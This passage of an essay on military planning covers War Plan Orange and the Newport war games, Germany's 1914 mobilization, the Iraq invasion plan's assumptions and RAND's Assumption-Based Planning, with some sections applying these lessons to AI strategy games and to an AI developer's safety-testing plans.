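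American planners gave each country a colour. The United States was Blue, Britain was Red and Japan was Orange, so the plan for war with Japan became War Plan Orange. After war broke out in Europe in 1939, planners replaced the colour plans with five "Rainbow" plans for fighting several enemies across two oceans. The standard history is Miller's *War Plan Orange* (1991), based on twenty years of research in formerly secret archives.

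### A fixed outline and a long argument about speed

The outline of Orange changed little in three decades. Japan would begin by seizing American outposts in the western Pacific, above all Guam and the Philippines. The American fleet would gather on its own side of the ocean, cross, defeat the Japanese fleet and blockade Japan until it gave in. Planners could keep this outline because the facts behind it changed slowly. Throughout the period, the Philippines were much closer to Japan than to California, and Japan depended on imports by sea.

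The planners disagreed about how fast the fleet should cross the Pacific. In Miller's terms, the "thrusters" wanted it to sail for the Philippines at once, while the "cautionaries" wanted it to advance in steps, capturing islands and building bases on the way. Admiral George Dewey and the naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan led the thrusters, and younger officers led the cautionaries. The dispute was partly generational, and The National Interest's *Could The U.S. Navy's War Plan Orange (For Fighting Japan) Be Used* describes veterans of the quick victory over Spain in 1898 clashing with more methodical juniors.

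Both sides had reasonable arguments. A fast crossing might save the garrison in the Philippines, whereas a slow one would leave it to surrender. But Manila is 4,767 nautical miles from Honolulu, a voyage of more than 16 days at 12 knots (4,767 ÷ 12 ≈ 397 hours), and Japanese submarines, destroyers and aircraft could attack for much of the way. The fleet would then need repairs, thousands of miles from a safe dockyard.

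### How a game worked

Vlahos (1980), in *The Blue Sword*, counted 318 surviving records of games from 1919 to 1941. Of the 136 strategic games, which simulated whole campaigns, 127 were against Japan. Of the 106 purely tactical games, which simulated single battles, 49 were against Japan, 52 against Britain and 5 against a German-Italian coalition. Few officers expected to fight Britain, but the Royal Navy was the toughest opponent available for practice.

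The staff divided the players, who were naval officers, into two teams. Each team wrote orders and plotted its ships on tracing paper behind a screen, while umpires combined both sets of tracks on a master chart. When the fleets met, the players moved to a tiled floor and fought with lead models in moves that represented three minutes each. Working out the effect of the big guns in a single move took 45 calculations and 200 pages of tables. The umpires also rated how much damage a ship could take, and a battleship would sink after 15 to 20 hits from 14-inch shells.

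Such a game could test whether a plan was consistent with distances, fuel, speeds and the known strength of weapons. Its results depended on the tables, so it could not reveal that a torpedo had twice the range the umpires thought. It also could not test anyone's nerve, as the college's founder, Stephen Luce, admitted.

### What changed the planners' minds

In many games the American fleet set out to relieve the Philippines, and players could see how much the crossing weakened it. In a 1923 game it reached the southern Philippines with 15 large warships still active. In 1928 only 10 battleships were afloat there at the end. In 1933 only 7 came through two massed torpedo attacks at night undamaged, and the Japanese battleships had not yet fought.

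A simple model of gunnery shows why this was so bad. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, argued during the First World War that when every ship can fire at every enemy ship, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers. By the early 1930s treaties allowed the United States 15 battleships and battlecruisers and Japan 9. With equally good ships, the American advantage at the start would be

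15² : 9² = 225 : 81,

or nearly three to one. With 7 American ships left it becomes 49 to 81, and Japan has the stronger fleet. This exaggerates the change, since damaged ships can still shoot, but it explains why a fleet that looked safely superior in Hawaii might lose in the Philippines.

Several players concluded that the dash could not be done. Vlahos calls the 1933 game the turning point. That year's "Big Game" was the month-long exercise that ended the course. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the naval analyst Norman Friedman writes that an evaluator's comments on it led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the war plan. The navy carried out the revised plan from 1943 to 1945.

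The game probably did more to settle an old argument than to produce a new idea. Cautionaries had been recommending a stepwise advance for years, and in Miller's account Rear Admiral Clarence Williams played a pivotal role. Vlahos's list includes a game for the class of 1930 in which an American convoy sailed from Truk, an atoll in the middle of Japan's island territories. The 1933 players added a detailed case in which the thrusters' plan failed under rules both sides had accepted. Wack later used the three-miracles scenario in much the same way against Shell's official future.

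Later games followed the slower route. In the 1935 game, the American fleet moved through Japan's Pacific islands and built a base at Truk. In the 1938 game, it went from Eniwetok to Ponape, Truk, Yap and Peleliu. A 1939 game began in the third year of the imagined war. Players had also worked on supply. In a 1929 game documented in 463 pages, a landing in the Philippines required about 450,000 men, 1.75 million tons of army supplies and 137 oil tankers.

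The college also advised on the design of carriers and cruisers, and only its graduates could join the navy's War Plans Division. Yet senior officers in Washington often ignored the games, according to a second essay from the Hoover Institution, which argues that they mattered mainly through the people who played them. By the start of the Second World War, 99% of the navy's admirals were graduates of the college (Hanley 2017, *Planning for the Kamikazes*). The college lost influence after 1933, but by then the navy had made most of the key decisions about its wartime fleet, according to the navy's summary of *Winning a Future War* (Friedman 2018).

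### The plan and the war

| | What planners and players mostly expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Japan attacks the western outposts, and the American battle fleet prepares to cross | Japanese carrier aircraft sink or damage all eight battleships at Pearl Harbor |
| Philippines | Relief by a fast crossing, or recapture after a long advance | The defenders of Bataan surrender in April 1942, and American forces return in October 1944 |
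| Advance | Island by island, with a main base at Truk | Island by island, bypassing Truk |
| Main battle | Lines of battleships decide the war | Carriers dominate, and no single battle ends the war |
| Final pressure | Blockade | Blockade, bombing of cities, two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack |

The island advance was the plan's greatest success. American forces took Eniwetok and Peleliu, as in the 1938 games, and skipped other stops because carrier aircraft could keep the Japanese bases there from interfering. The blockade also worked, though American submarines contributed more than planners had expected. Submarines took up about 3% of the game rules but sank more than half of the Japanese merchant tonnage lost in the war.

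The worst failure came at the opening of the war, in an attack that officers had already considered. StrategyPage's *Wargaming and the Pacific War* notes that fleet exercises between the wars had included surprise carrier strikes on Pearl Harbor. Officers had rehearsed the attack from the attacker's side, but those in Hawaii in December 1941 were not ready to defend against it. A rehearsal is of little use for defence unless someone turns its result into patrols, alarms and standing orders.

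Aircraft took up a quarter of the game rules, against 9% for gunfire, and the rules fully recognised that carriers could attack ships with bombs and torpedoes. But players treated aircraft chiefly as support for battleships, so the common criticism that Orange's planners overlooked the carrier is only half right. Vlahos thinks using aircraft this way was reasonable given the aircraft of the time. Better aircraft had made it wrong by 1942, although officers who had never flown had learned at Newport what a carrier could do. William Halsey, for example, arrived as a destroyer specialist, left to seek flight training, and became a successful carrier commander.

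The games also stopped too early, since none of those Vlahos studied included an invasion of Japan. Players assumed that a blockade would be enough. In a December 1933 discussion, some officers questioned this assumption and remarked that Japan feared air attacks on its cities. In 1945, American staffs had to prepare an invasion without any such rehearsal.

### Nimitz's claim that only the kamikaze surprised him

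Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in World War II, told students in *An Address to Naval War College* (Nimitz, 1960) that officers had played out the war with Japan in war games in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", except the kamikazes, Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships.

Hanley rightly calls this an overstatement. The loss of the battle fleet in harbour was a surprise, and none of the short descriptions in Vlahos's list mentions a game that began that way. American commanders were also slow to learn how far Japanese torpedoes could travel. No game of the 1930s included the atomic bomb, which helped to end the war.

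Nimitz made the claim at his old college 15 years after the victory, and it has become vaguer since. In a talk reported in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, the historian Craig Symonds describes him as saying that players had anticipated every event but the kamikaze "at some level". That version is almost impossible to disprove, because after 127 gamed campaigns against Japan, nearly anything that happened would resemble some game. A fairer test is whether the navy had changed its plans, ships or training because of what a game had shown. It had done so for the island advance, but not for the defence of Pearl Harbor.

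Nimitz made a more modest claim on 2 December 1941, five days before the attack, when he told the graduating class that the college had "strengthened and regularized" their reasoning. Jon Scott Logel, a professor in the college's war gaming department, takes a similar view in a third essay for the Hoover Institution. He argues that the games gave officers experience of making decisions under uncertainty, and that the war was fundamentally different from the one they had expected. This is de Geus's argument for planning as learning. It fits most of the evidence, but it understates how well the planners foresaw the island campaign.

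The American victory proves little about the value of the war games, because the United States could build far more ships than Japan and luck also mattered. The historian Ian Toll says in ChinaTalk's *Engineering Victory Over Japan* that codebreaking put three American carriers in the right place at Midway in June 1942, but that the United States could still have lost the battle. Japan's navy also had a long tradition of war games. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* reports that the Japanese games became deterministic between the wars, with officers treating a game's outcome as evidence of what would happen at sea.

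### What naming the adversary shows and hides

Naming an adversary lets planners work with facts instead of general worries. Orange's planners could measure distances, count Japanese ships and list the islands where a fleet could anchor. They could also reason from Japan's interests and expect, for instance, that a country short of raw materials would fight to keep its sea routes open. Naming Japan also gave them a reason to work out how many tankers they needed, which a plan against "a Pacific power" would not have done.

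Planners then risk treating the adversary as fixed. Augier, Barrett and Mullen (2021), in *Assumptionitis in Strategy*, warn against assuming that an enemy shares one's own objectives or is not also looking for countermeasures. The Newport war games were open to both errors because American officers played the Japanese side. An American playing Orange could make clever moves, but he had learned the same doctrine as his opponents and probably expected the same kind of decisive battle.

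Naming Japan also encouraged officers to see the war as certain. Vlahos quotes a young Nimitz on "the struggle that is certain to come", and shows that lectures and student papers mixed sober analysis with crude racial stereotypes. Meanwhile, Japanese officers were forming an equally hostile view of America. Such views can keep a peacetime navy alert, but they are a bad guide to what an opponent wants or might accept.

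The focus on Japan also left less attention for other opponents. Only 9 of the 136 strategic games had an opponent other than Japan, yet by 1940 Germany looked like the greater threat. In a memorandum that November, Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, recommended defeating Germany first and staying on the defensive in the Pacific. The Rainbow plans kept much of Orange's work on the Pacific but gave up its central assumption, that the United States would fight Japan alone and with its whole fleet.

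### Games about AI

People who study AI strategy have started to run their own games. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) presents an early one, which its designers hoped would identify critical decisions and expose gaps in research. They describe role-play as a way to "predict a possible future if certain strategies are employed". The record of the Newport war games supports their other aims, such as education, more than it supports prediction.

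The best-documented AI game is Intelligence Rising, in which players act for governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Races between developers tended to be destabilising, and players often reached international agreements that proved hard to maintain. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, since a lead is worth less if rivals can steal it. These warnings are useful, but facilitators also design the rules and interpret the play, so a recurring pattern may be a product of the game rather than a feature of the real world. RAND has run exercises on the sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence, which are closer to crisis rehearsals than to Newport's long campaigns.

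AI games lack three conditions that made Orange useful. The most obvious is repetition by the same community. Newport's students played for most of a year, under staff who revised the rules from one class to the next, and some returned later as instructors. Most people who play an AI game do so once, for a day or less, although Intelligence Rising was run nearly as often as the Newport games, with 43 games in four years (about 11 a year) compared with 318 in 22 years (about 14 a year).

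The Newport games also dealt with fairly stable technology. A battleship served for decades, and umpires could base their tables on gunnery trials and check their ideas against exercises with real ships. Even so, aircraft improved faster than the players' ideas of how a battle would go. In an AI game, a list of what the systems can do may be out of date within months. The umpire must also decide whether a company's safety work has succeeded, which can't be looked up in a table of trial results.

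Finally, Newport's players went on to hold the posts they had rehearsed. Nobody can predict as confidently who will run the leading AI companies, or advise a president about them, when transformative AI arrives, but if it arrives within a year, many of those people are already in their jobs. A developer could have its own chief executive, head of security and board members play themselves, and ask people who have worked for a rival to play that rival. It could also change the rival from game to game, since a company that always rehearses a race with China, as in *AI 2027*, may be poorly prepared for a race with a competitor in the same city.

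The 1933 game suggests that such players could test whether an assumed advantage would last. Karnofsky assumed that Magma could delay deployment by 6 to 24 months, much as the thrusters assumed their fleet would still be superior when it reached Manila. Players could start with a 12-month lead and subtract from it whenever an employee leaves with useful knowledge, a thief copies a model or a rival responds to the delay by cutting its own testing. If the lead usually runs out before the safety work is finished, the company should change the plan while it still has the lead.

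## Germany in 1914 and Iraq in 2003: war plans that allowed for one course of events

On the evening of 1 August 1914, shortly after ordering mobilization, Kaiser Wilhelm II told his chief of staff to send the whole army against Russia and leave France alone, but learned that the General Staff had no current plan for doing this. The American navy, by contrast, had argued for thirty years about how fast to cross the Pacific, and could still choose the slower advance after war with Japan had begun.

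### Mobilization by rail

Most of Germany's wartime soldiers were civilians until the mobilization order came. They then had to report to their depots, collect rifles and horses, and travel with their units to the frontier, nearly all of them by train and within about two weeks. An army corps filled about 140 trains, and its supplies filled as many again. Between 2 and 18 August, about 2,150 trains crossed the Hohenzollern Bridge at Cologne, or one every ten or eleven minutes, day and night.

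Nobody can redirect one train on a line that full without delaying the trains behind it. Each train also had to return empty for another unit. Food, fodder and shells were waiting where each corps was due to arrive, so a corps sent to the other end of the country would have been far from its supplies. The staff's railway section spent months on each year's timetable, which came into force on 1 April.

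The plan also had an unusually early deadline. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, meant to attack France through Belgium without invading the Netherlands, so his strongest armies had to squeeze past the fortified city of Liège. He wanted to seize the city in the first days, before the Belgians had fully manned its defences. Russia could mobilize and then wait, but Germany's plan required it to invade a neutral country almost at once.

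### The eastern plan that lapsed in 1913

Until the spring of 1913, the German General Staff kept a second plan up to date for sending most of the army east. Moltke then stopped the work, and his argument was reasonable. France had been Russia's ally since the 1890s and would very probably join any war, so a German army deep in Poland would have left the Rhineland exposed while the Russians retreated. Preparing two full timetables a year for one likely war also seemed a waste of good officers' time.

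By August 1914 the eastern plan was sixteen months out of date. The Kaiser had just signed the mobilization order when a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London. The British foreign secretary seemed to be offering to keep both Britain and France neutral if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and wanted to march east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that trying would produce a disorderly crowd without supplies. As a compromise, the army would assemble in the west as planned, and troops could move east afterwards. Against Moltke's wishes, the Kaiser also ordered a division at Trier not to enter Luxembourg. Late that night King George V replied that there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead.

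Much of this comes from Moltke, who wrote his account later that year after losing his post. Hermann von Staab, a general from the railway section, disputed Moltke's claim that a change was impossible. In a 1925 book, he used detailed charts to argue that he could have had four of the seven western armies in the east by 15 August. Staab was defending his section's reputation, and nobody could test his charts. But late in August Moltke moved two corps from Belgium to East Prussia by rail, so troops could be redirected by rail once the first deployment was over.

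An up-to-date eastern plan would not have changed that night's outcome, because Britain had not actually made the offer. It could have mattered in the preceding week, when German leaders who wanted to respond to Russia's mobilization had only one military option, which included attacking France and Belgium.

### What historians dispute about the Schlieffen Plan

Popular accounts call this the Schlieffen Plan, after Moltke's predecessor Alfred von Schlieffen, who wrote a memorandum around the end of 1905 about a huge sweep through the Low Countries and around Paris. Terence Zuber, a historian and former American army officer, argued from 1999 onwards that the memorandum was never a war plan. He pointed out that it called for about two dozen divisions that Germany didn't have, and read it as a case for a larger army. In Zuber's view, German generals invented the "plan" after the war so that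 they could blame Moltke for spoiling it.

Terence Holmes, Robert Foley, Annika Mombauer and others disagreed with Zuber. Holmes argued that Schlieffen needed the missing divisions only for the later stages around Paris, and other critics used surviving deployment records to show that Schlieffen did intend an offensive through Belgium. Most specialists now agree with the critics on that point, though Zuber made them more careful about treating one memorandum as the plan for 1914.

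The dispute is about what Schlieffen intended and how closely Moltke followed him. It doesn't change the fact that in 1914 Germany sent seven of its eight armies west, attacked through Belgium, and had no up-to-date alternative plan.

Marshall (2011), a retired brigadier general who had worked on plans at US European Command, uses the German case in *The Joker Is Wild* to warn American staff officers about untested assumptions. He writes that the Germans assumed they could defeat France in six weeks and that Britain would stay out. The claim about Britain is doubtful, because Moltke had allowed for a British force in France. He thought it would be too small to matter, and prepared very little for being wrong about its size or effect.

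### The assumptions in the Iraq plan

American planners had much more time. In November 2001, sixteen months before the invasion, President George W. Bush asked for a plan to invade Iraq. Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, drew it up under General Tommy Franks. *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton, 2007) reproduces the briefing slides that his staff prepared in 2002. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. *After Saddam*, an assessment that RAND researchers finished for the US Army in 2004, describes further assumptions that senior officials held.

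| What planners or officials assumed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A "broad-based, credible provisional government" would exist by the day of the invasion | The United States and Britain governed as occupiers until June 2004 |
| Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons and not fight | The army and police largely dispersed |
| Iraqi ministries would keep working | Looters wrecked many of them |
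| Iraqis would welcome the invaders, and the country would be stable | An insurgency began within months |
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction | Inspectors found no stockpiles |
| The phase after the fighting would last "months" | American troops stayed until the end of 2011 |

Some of these assumptions contradicted the plan they were supposed to support. Battle and Blanton reprint an observation by the journalist Michael Gordon and the retired general Bernard Trainor that the invading force was far too small to guard hundreds of suspected weapons sites or close the borders. If the weapons had existed, smugglers might have carried them out of the country during the invasion, so a plan that assumed they existed needed a larger army.

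Planners also made assumptions about who would be responsible for the aftermath. RAND found that senior commanders expected civilians to take charge after the fighting, while the interagency group that planned reconstruction expected the Iraqis to handle stabilization themselves. Both groups could therefore concentrate on other work.

### Planned and actual troop levels

The plan that Franks inherited called for more than 380,000 troops. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted a smaller force, and by the end of 2001 the figure was 275,000. The April 2002 version started with 180,000 troops and rose to 250,000. Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit* describes the best-known slide, which shows troop numbers falling from 270,000 to 5,000 over the 45 months to December 2006.

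| Date | Planned | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2003 | 270,000, in the 2002 slide | Disputed (see below) |
| Autumn 2003 | 30,000 to 40,000, as officials expected shortly before the war | Roughly 130,000 |
| January 2006 | Nearing 5,000, in the 2002 slide | About 160,000 |
| December 2006 | 5,000, in the 2002 slide | 135,000 to 140,000 |

The January 2006 figure comes from HeraldNet's *War game predicted Iraq trouble*. For December 2006, The Washington Times (2006) gave about 135,000 troops and Salon (2007) about 140,000, or 27 to 28 times the planned number. In January 2007, Bush announced that he was sending 21,500 more.

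Estimates of the size of the invasion force vary with which troops are counted. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) implies that Rumsfeld approved about 160,000. Boing Boing (2006) quotes an Associated Press report in which the Pentagon said 250,000 American ground troops were "inside Iraq" a week after the invasion, but that figure probably covers the whole region.

Lieutenant General David McKiernan also replaced the slide's plan, from the August 2002 briefings, with one that used a larger invading force, and Rumsfeld had in effect accepted it by the end of the year. But officials became more optimistic about the aftermath. If the troop decline on the slide was roughly even, more than 200,000 troops would still have been in Iraq in autumn 2003. By early 2003, officials expected fewer than a fifth as many to be there then.

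The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006) describes an argument over troop numbers that changed between the run-up to the war, the fighting and the insurgency. It calls the real story much more complex than the common belief that the generals asked for more troops and civilian officials refused. RAND's findings support this. Franks wanted Washington to handle the "day after" while he handled the war, so the optimism suited him as well as Rumsfeld.

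### Which warnings were available

In 1999 Franks's predecessor, General Anthony Zinni, noticed that he had a plan to defeat Iraq's army but none to rebuild the country, so he organised an exercise called Desert Crossing. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 70 people took part in the main seminar at the end of June, including staff from the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. They assumed that the operation would need 400,000 troops. CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* reports that the troops would be needed largely to keep order and seal the borders.

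The exercise's after-action report, which Strother quotes, warned of "rival forces bidding for power", fragmentation along religious and ethnic lines, and bloodshed as factions tried to eliminate their enemies. It said a new government might fail if Iraqis saw it as weak or subservient to outsiders. It also predicted trouble with any exit strategy, because the countries and groups involved would want different things for Iraq.

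Zinni asked civilian departments to take on parts of a reconstruction plan, and by his account they were not interested. He also said that before the invasion he told Central Command to revisit Desert Crossing, but the staff had never heard of it. Major General Victor Renuart, who served under Franks, said instead that planners had considered its conclusions and rejected them because they called for a bigger force. Renuart's account is more troubling than forgetting would be, because it suggests that planners judged a warning by whether it fitted the force they had already chosen.

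More warnings came while there was still time to act on them. At Central Command's main rehearsal in December 2002, observers pointed out that the war plans had no detailed section on the aftermath. The Joint Chiefs of Staff responded by creating a planning team from outside Central Command, Task Force IV. The main planners outranked its director, a one-star general, and the team had disbanded by the end of March. In February, officials from every agency involved in reconstruction met for two days and found that nobody had settled who would provide security after the war. A few days later the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that the occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz answered that it was hard to conceive of needing more troops to stabilize Iraq than to conquer it.

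Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. Officials heeded one warning, about refugees and shortages of food and medicine, and prepared detailed relief plans for several scenarios, but that crisis never came. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, also reads Desert Crossing as showing that Iraq might have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops there. More troops might have prevented much of the looting, but the record doesn't show that they would have prevented the insurgency.

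The warnings did justify a second plan. *Mission Not Accomplished* (Bensahel, 2006) lists the lack of contingency planning for other outcomes among the main faults of the prewar work. Bensahel was also lead author on the RAND assessment, so the two judgments are not independent.

### What American doctrine requires

Under the 2020 edition of Joint Publication 5-0, the American doctrine on joint planning, planners may use an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. They may not assume away an enemy's abilities. An assumption fills a gap in knowledge that would otherwise stop the work, so planners should find out the answer instead if they can. The latest edition is dated 1 July 2025, according to *Joint Campaigning* (2026), an Air Command and Staff College course syllabus.

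According to an earlier edition quoted by Marshall, the commander and staff must review assumptions continually, and the staff should try to resolve all of them before issuing the order to carry out the plan. The commander's list of critical information requirements, which are questions the staff must answer to support a decision, should include whatever would confirm or refute an assumption. Subordinate commanders treat their superiors' assumptions as true unless they have proof to the contrary, but should challenge any that look unrealistic, which is difficult for a colonel to do in practice.

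A branch plan is an option prepared in advance for changing the mission, direction or forces if events develop in a way that planners have foreseen. Marshall gives the example of evacuating civilians from a foreign city. Planners may assume that people can reach the collection points. If they can't, soldiers may have to fetch them, which takes more vehicles and perhaps a different force. A staff that has prepared this branch knows how many vehicles it needs and where they are. According to NDU Press (2017), the 2017 edition extended the idea by making war plans branches of the campaigns that commands conduct in peacetime. Commands should use those campaigns to reduce uncertainty in the war plans' assumptions.

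Marshall's main complaint is that staffs stop managing assumptions once they have written the plan. Unwritten assumptions are even harder to manage. He adds that decision charts usually imply waiting until information is nearly complete, and that few include the risk of waiting. He recommends rating each assumption by its likelihood, by the damage if it fails, and by how much a small change in conditions would alter the result, then preparing branch plans for the sensitive ones.

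The Iraq plan, which is older than the editions quoted here, broke these rules. Planners assumed there would be a friendly provisional government, but they didn't need that assumption to keep planning, since they could have planned for a period without one. Secrecy made the assumption harder to challenge, because only a few people took part, described on one slide as "a very small group". When repeated requests for guidance went unanswered, each agency made its own assumptions about the aftermath.

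The assumption that there would be a provisional government is also the clearest case of one that planners kept using after it had failed. It could be checked on the day of the invasion, when no such government existed. Officials still expected to hand over power quickly, and the office in charge of reconstruction had been told that it would need no plan for governing Iraq. In late April, after the looting of Baghdad, Rumsfeld cancelled the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division. The United States did not set up a full occupation authority until May.

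DefenceTalk's *The End of the Iraq War Offers Lessons for Withdrawal from Afghanistan* reports that RAND later found that almost nothing about the final handover to the Iraqis went as planned, again mainly because of the assumptions behind the plans.

### What a second branch would cost an AI developer

Moltke understood within minutes what the telegram from London would mean for his plan, but he had no other plan ready. In Iraq, evidence against the plan's assumptions came in over months, but the people with authority to change the plan kept those assumptions. A developer preparing for transformative AI could fail in either way, and each failure would need a different remedy.

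To avoid Moltke's position, an AI company has to make preparations that it will probably never use. Suppose Magma, the company in Karnofsky's nearcast, plans to spend a six-month lead on testing. A backup plan for a one-month lead would need a shorter list of tests in order of importance, outside experts who have agreed to start at short notice, and reserved computing power. If six of Magma's sixty safety researchers work on this, the main plan loses a tenth of its staff. Anyone who wants to cancel the work will argue much as Moltke did in 1913, and will be right that the main plan is more likely to be used and that the staff are overstretched.

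To decide whether to prepare a branch in advance, Magma can compare how long the preparation would take with how much warning it expects. A railway timetable took months to prepare, and the Kaiser's telegram came without warning. If Magma could write a new testing schedule in two days, it can wait until it needs one. It can't hire specialists or negotiate access to another company's computers that quickly. It could prepare those slow parts in advance and leave the rest, which would take much less work than preparing a complete second plan.

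A branch plan alone would not have been enough in Iraq, because someone also had to decide that the main plan had failed. Each important assumption therefore needs an owner, a named person who must say by a fixed date whether it still holds. The head of a project that benefits from a lead should not own the assumption "our rivals are six months behind", and neither should someone as junior as the director of Task Force IV.

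The review date depends on how long the branch takes to start. If Magma plans to release a model on 1 December and outside testers need ten weeks, the owner has to report by 22 September. A review in November would leave too little time for the tests. Franks's original concept for the invasion allowed 30 days' notice and 60 days to deploy, together about as long as the interval between the December rehearsal and the invasion. When the observers raised the problem, there was therefore still time to send more troops for the aftermath, but only if the decision came almost immediately.

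Magma should also decide beforehand what happens if an assumption's owner can't tell whether it still holds. In the Iraq plan, an assumption stayed in force unless someone powerful enough removed it. Magma could instead treat an assumption as false, and start the branch plan, if nobody has confirmed it by its review date. This will produce false alarms, and a company with fifty such assumptions would spend its time on paperwork. The rule is practical only for the few assumptions whose failure would force a real change of plan. RAND had already developed a method for finding them.

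## How RAND tested the US Army's assumptions after the Cold War

RAND developed the method while helping the US Army with Army 21, a project to work out how the Army should fight up to 30 years ahead. The Army had relied on extrapolating trends. RAND's researchers joined the project in 1987. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed recall in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* that the researchers already doubted trends were much use over such a long period. Two years later the Soviet empire began to collapse, and the Army became unsure even about the near future.

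### Why RAND gave up on trends

Like the energy forecasters whom Robinson criticised, the Army's planners projected trends forward and planned for the most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, accept this as a good foundation when that future has, say, at least a 50% chance of coming true. The most likely future several decades ahead seldom has that good a chance. The probabilities multiply, as they do for the conditions in Shell's three-miracles scenario, so if ten independent trends are each 90% likely to continue, the chance that all ten will is only about 35%.

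During the Cold War, planners could be fairly certain that the Soviet Union would remain the main threat for another 10 to 20 years, and they mostly had to choose how best to meet it. Once that threat was gone, they had to ask what the Army was for. A common response was to plan for a worst case that combined every known threat, but if one of those threats faded, nobody could tell which parts of the plan to drop without starting again.

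In *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, Ben-Horin and Schwarz (1988) had suggested that the Army consider variations on its existing doctrine for the next 10 to 15 years and separately compare several speculative visions of war 30 to 40 years away. Dewar and colleagues connected the distant future with the present plan more directly. They identified the assumptions about the world already built into the plan, then looked for events that could prove them wrong.

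### The five steps

Assumption-Based Planning, as they called it, has five steps:

1. Find the important assumptions. An assumption is any claim about the future that an organisation's plans or operations rest on, and it is important if those plans would have to change significantly without it.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period that the plan covers.
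3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Define shaping actions. These are steps to take now to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail when failure would be welcome.
5. Define hedging actions, which are steps to take now to be better prepared if an assumption fails.

An assumption is "important" here if the Army would have to operate differently when it turned out to be false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and it had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to do so. But the assumption was not important in this sense, because the Army would operate in the same way if it had to fight a war alone. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* uses the clearer term "load-bearing" for important assumptions.

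Army officers grasped the method quickly, partly because they already plan battles this way. Suppose a commander expects the enemy to come through one valley. An observation post in the next valley provides a signpost. Blocking the road through that valley is a shaping action because it makes the enemy more likely to take the expected route. Keeping troops where they can reach either valley is a hedge.

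Hedging takes the most work because planners have to suppose that an assumption has already failed and plan again from there. Dewar and colleagues recommend writing a short description of a world in which the assumption has failed. This description resembles a nearcast, except that the planners choose the change by looking for a weak point in their own plan.

### 23 assumptions and four worlds

RAND's researchers chose AirLand Battle-Future, a September 1990 draft of the Army's next doctrine, as the plan to examine because it was coherent and they could question the people who had written it. The two groups agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit.

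To find events that might break these assumptions, the researchers used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately and see one another's answers between rounds. Participants were asked to imagine waking up after 30 years, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to guess what the Army now did and how it fought, but first they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. In the second round, each participant read everyone's questions and wrote ten new ones. In the third, they ranked their own questions and explained how each was relevant to how the Army would fight. Fourteen of the 16 participants finished the survey.

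Experts who are asked for predictions tend to extrapolate the news. The researchers asked for questions instead, which showed them which changes the experts thought both possible and important. But all the participants worked at RAND, nearly half of them as serving officers on attachment, so they may have shared blind spots.

The researchers then matched the questions with the assumptions. They had no systematic procedure for this and relied on discussion. They carried four pairs forward:

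| What the Army assumed | What an expert would ask on waking |
| --- | --- |
| It will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any country have forces that could threaten the United States? |
| The new doctrine will cover most of the Army's operations | Has the Army taken on more missions at home? |
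| American long-range weapons will be militarily effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? |

At a three-day workshop, military participants took each assumption and worked out the details of a world in which it had failed. In the first world, the United Nations keeps the peace with regional armies, and the US Army has little to do abroad. The participants redesigned the Army around a small combat force of three to five divisions, a large body of reservists for domestic work, and regular soldiers who train the reserves. They preferred this world to the present one and proposed shaping actions to bring it about. They would have missed this opportunity if they had treated every failed assumption as a threat.

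### Long-range weapons, from assumption to hedge

The Army's draft doctrine depended on long-range weapons but never stated the assumption that they would work. To show that the draft made this assumption, RAND's researchers had to collect the passages that relied on the weapons and point out that it didn't discuss what to do if they failed.

In the workshop's hypothetical world, other countries had acquired defences against precision guidance and stealth, the technologies that gave American weapons their advantage. The participants found signposts for this fairly easily: demonstrations of such defences, their adoption by armed forces, and their spread to other countries. Engineers know roughly how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a working system, so the Army could use the first demonstration to estimate when American weapons would lose their advantage.

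The weapons might also fail suddenly in a war, as when Arab forces surprised Israel with anti-tank weapons in 1973. It would then be too late for the Army to start a research programme, so the main shaping action was to spend enough on research to keep ahead of other countries' defences. Dewar and colleagues also conclude that the risk of surprise calls for an immediate hedge, but they don't name one. This is a pity, because hedging is the hardest step and this is their clearest example. The Army might, for example, have written and practised a doctrine for fighting at shorter range.

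RAND is more precise about when to start hedging, which, as with a branch plan, depends on how long the preparation takes. In its example, if an assumption is safe for 25 years and the hedge takes eight years to prepare, work on the hedge can wait 17 years. If the assumption is safe for 20 years and the hedge takes 20 years, work must start today, even if no signpost has appeared.

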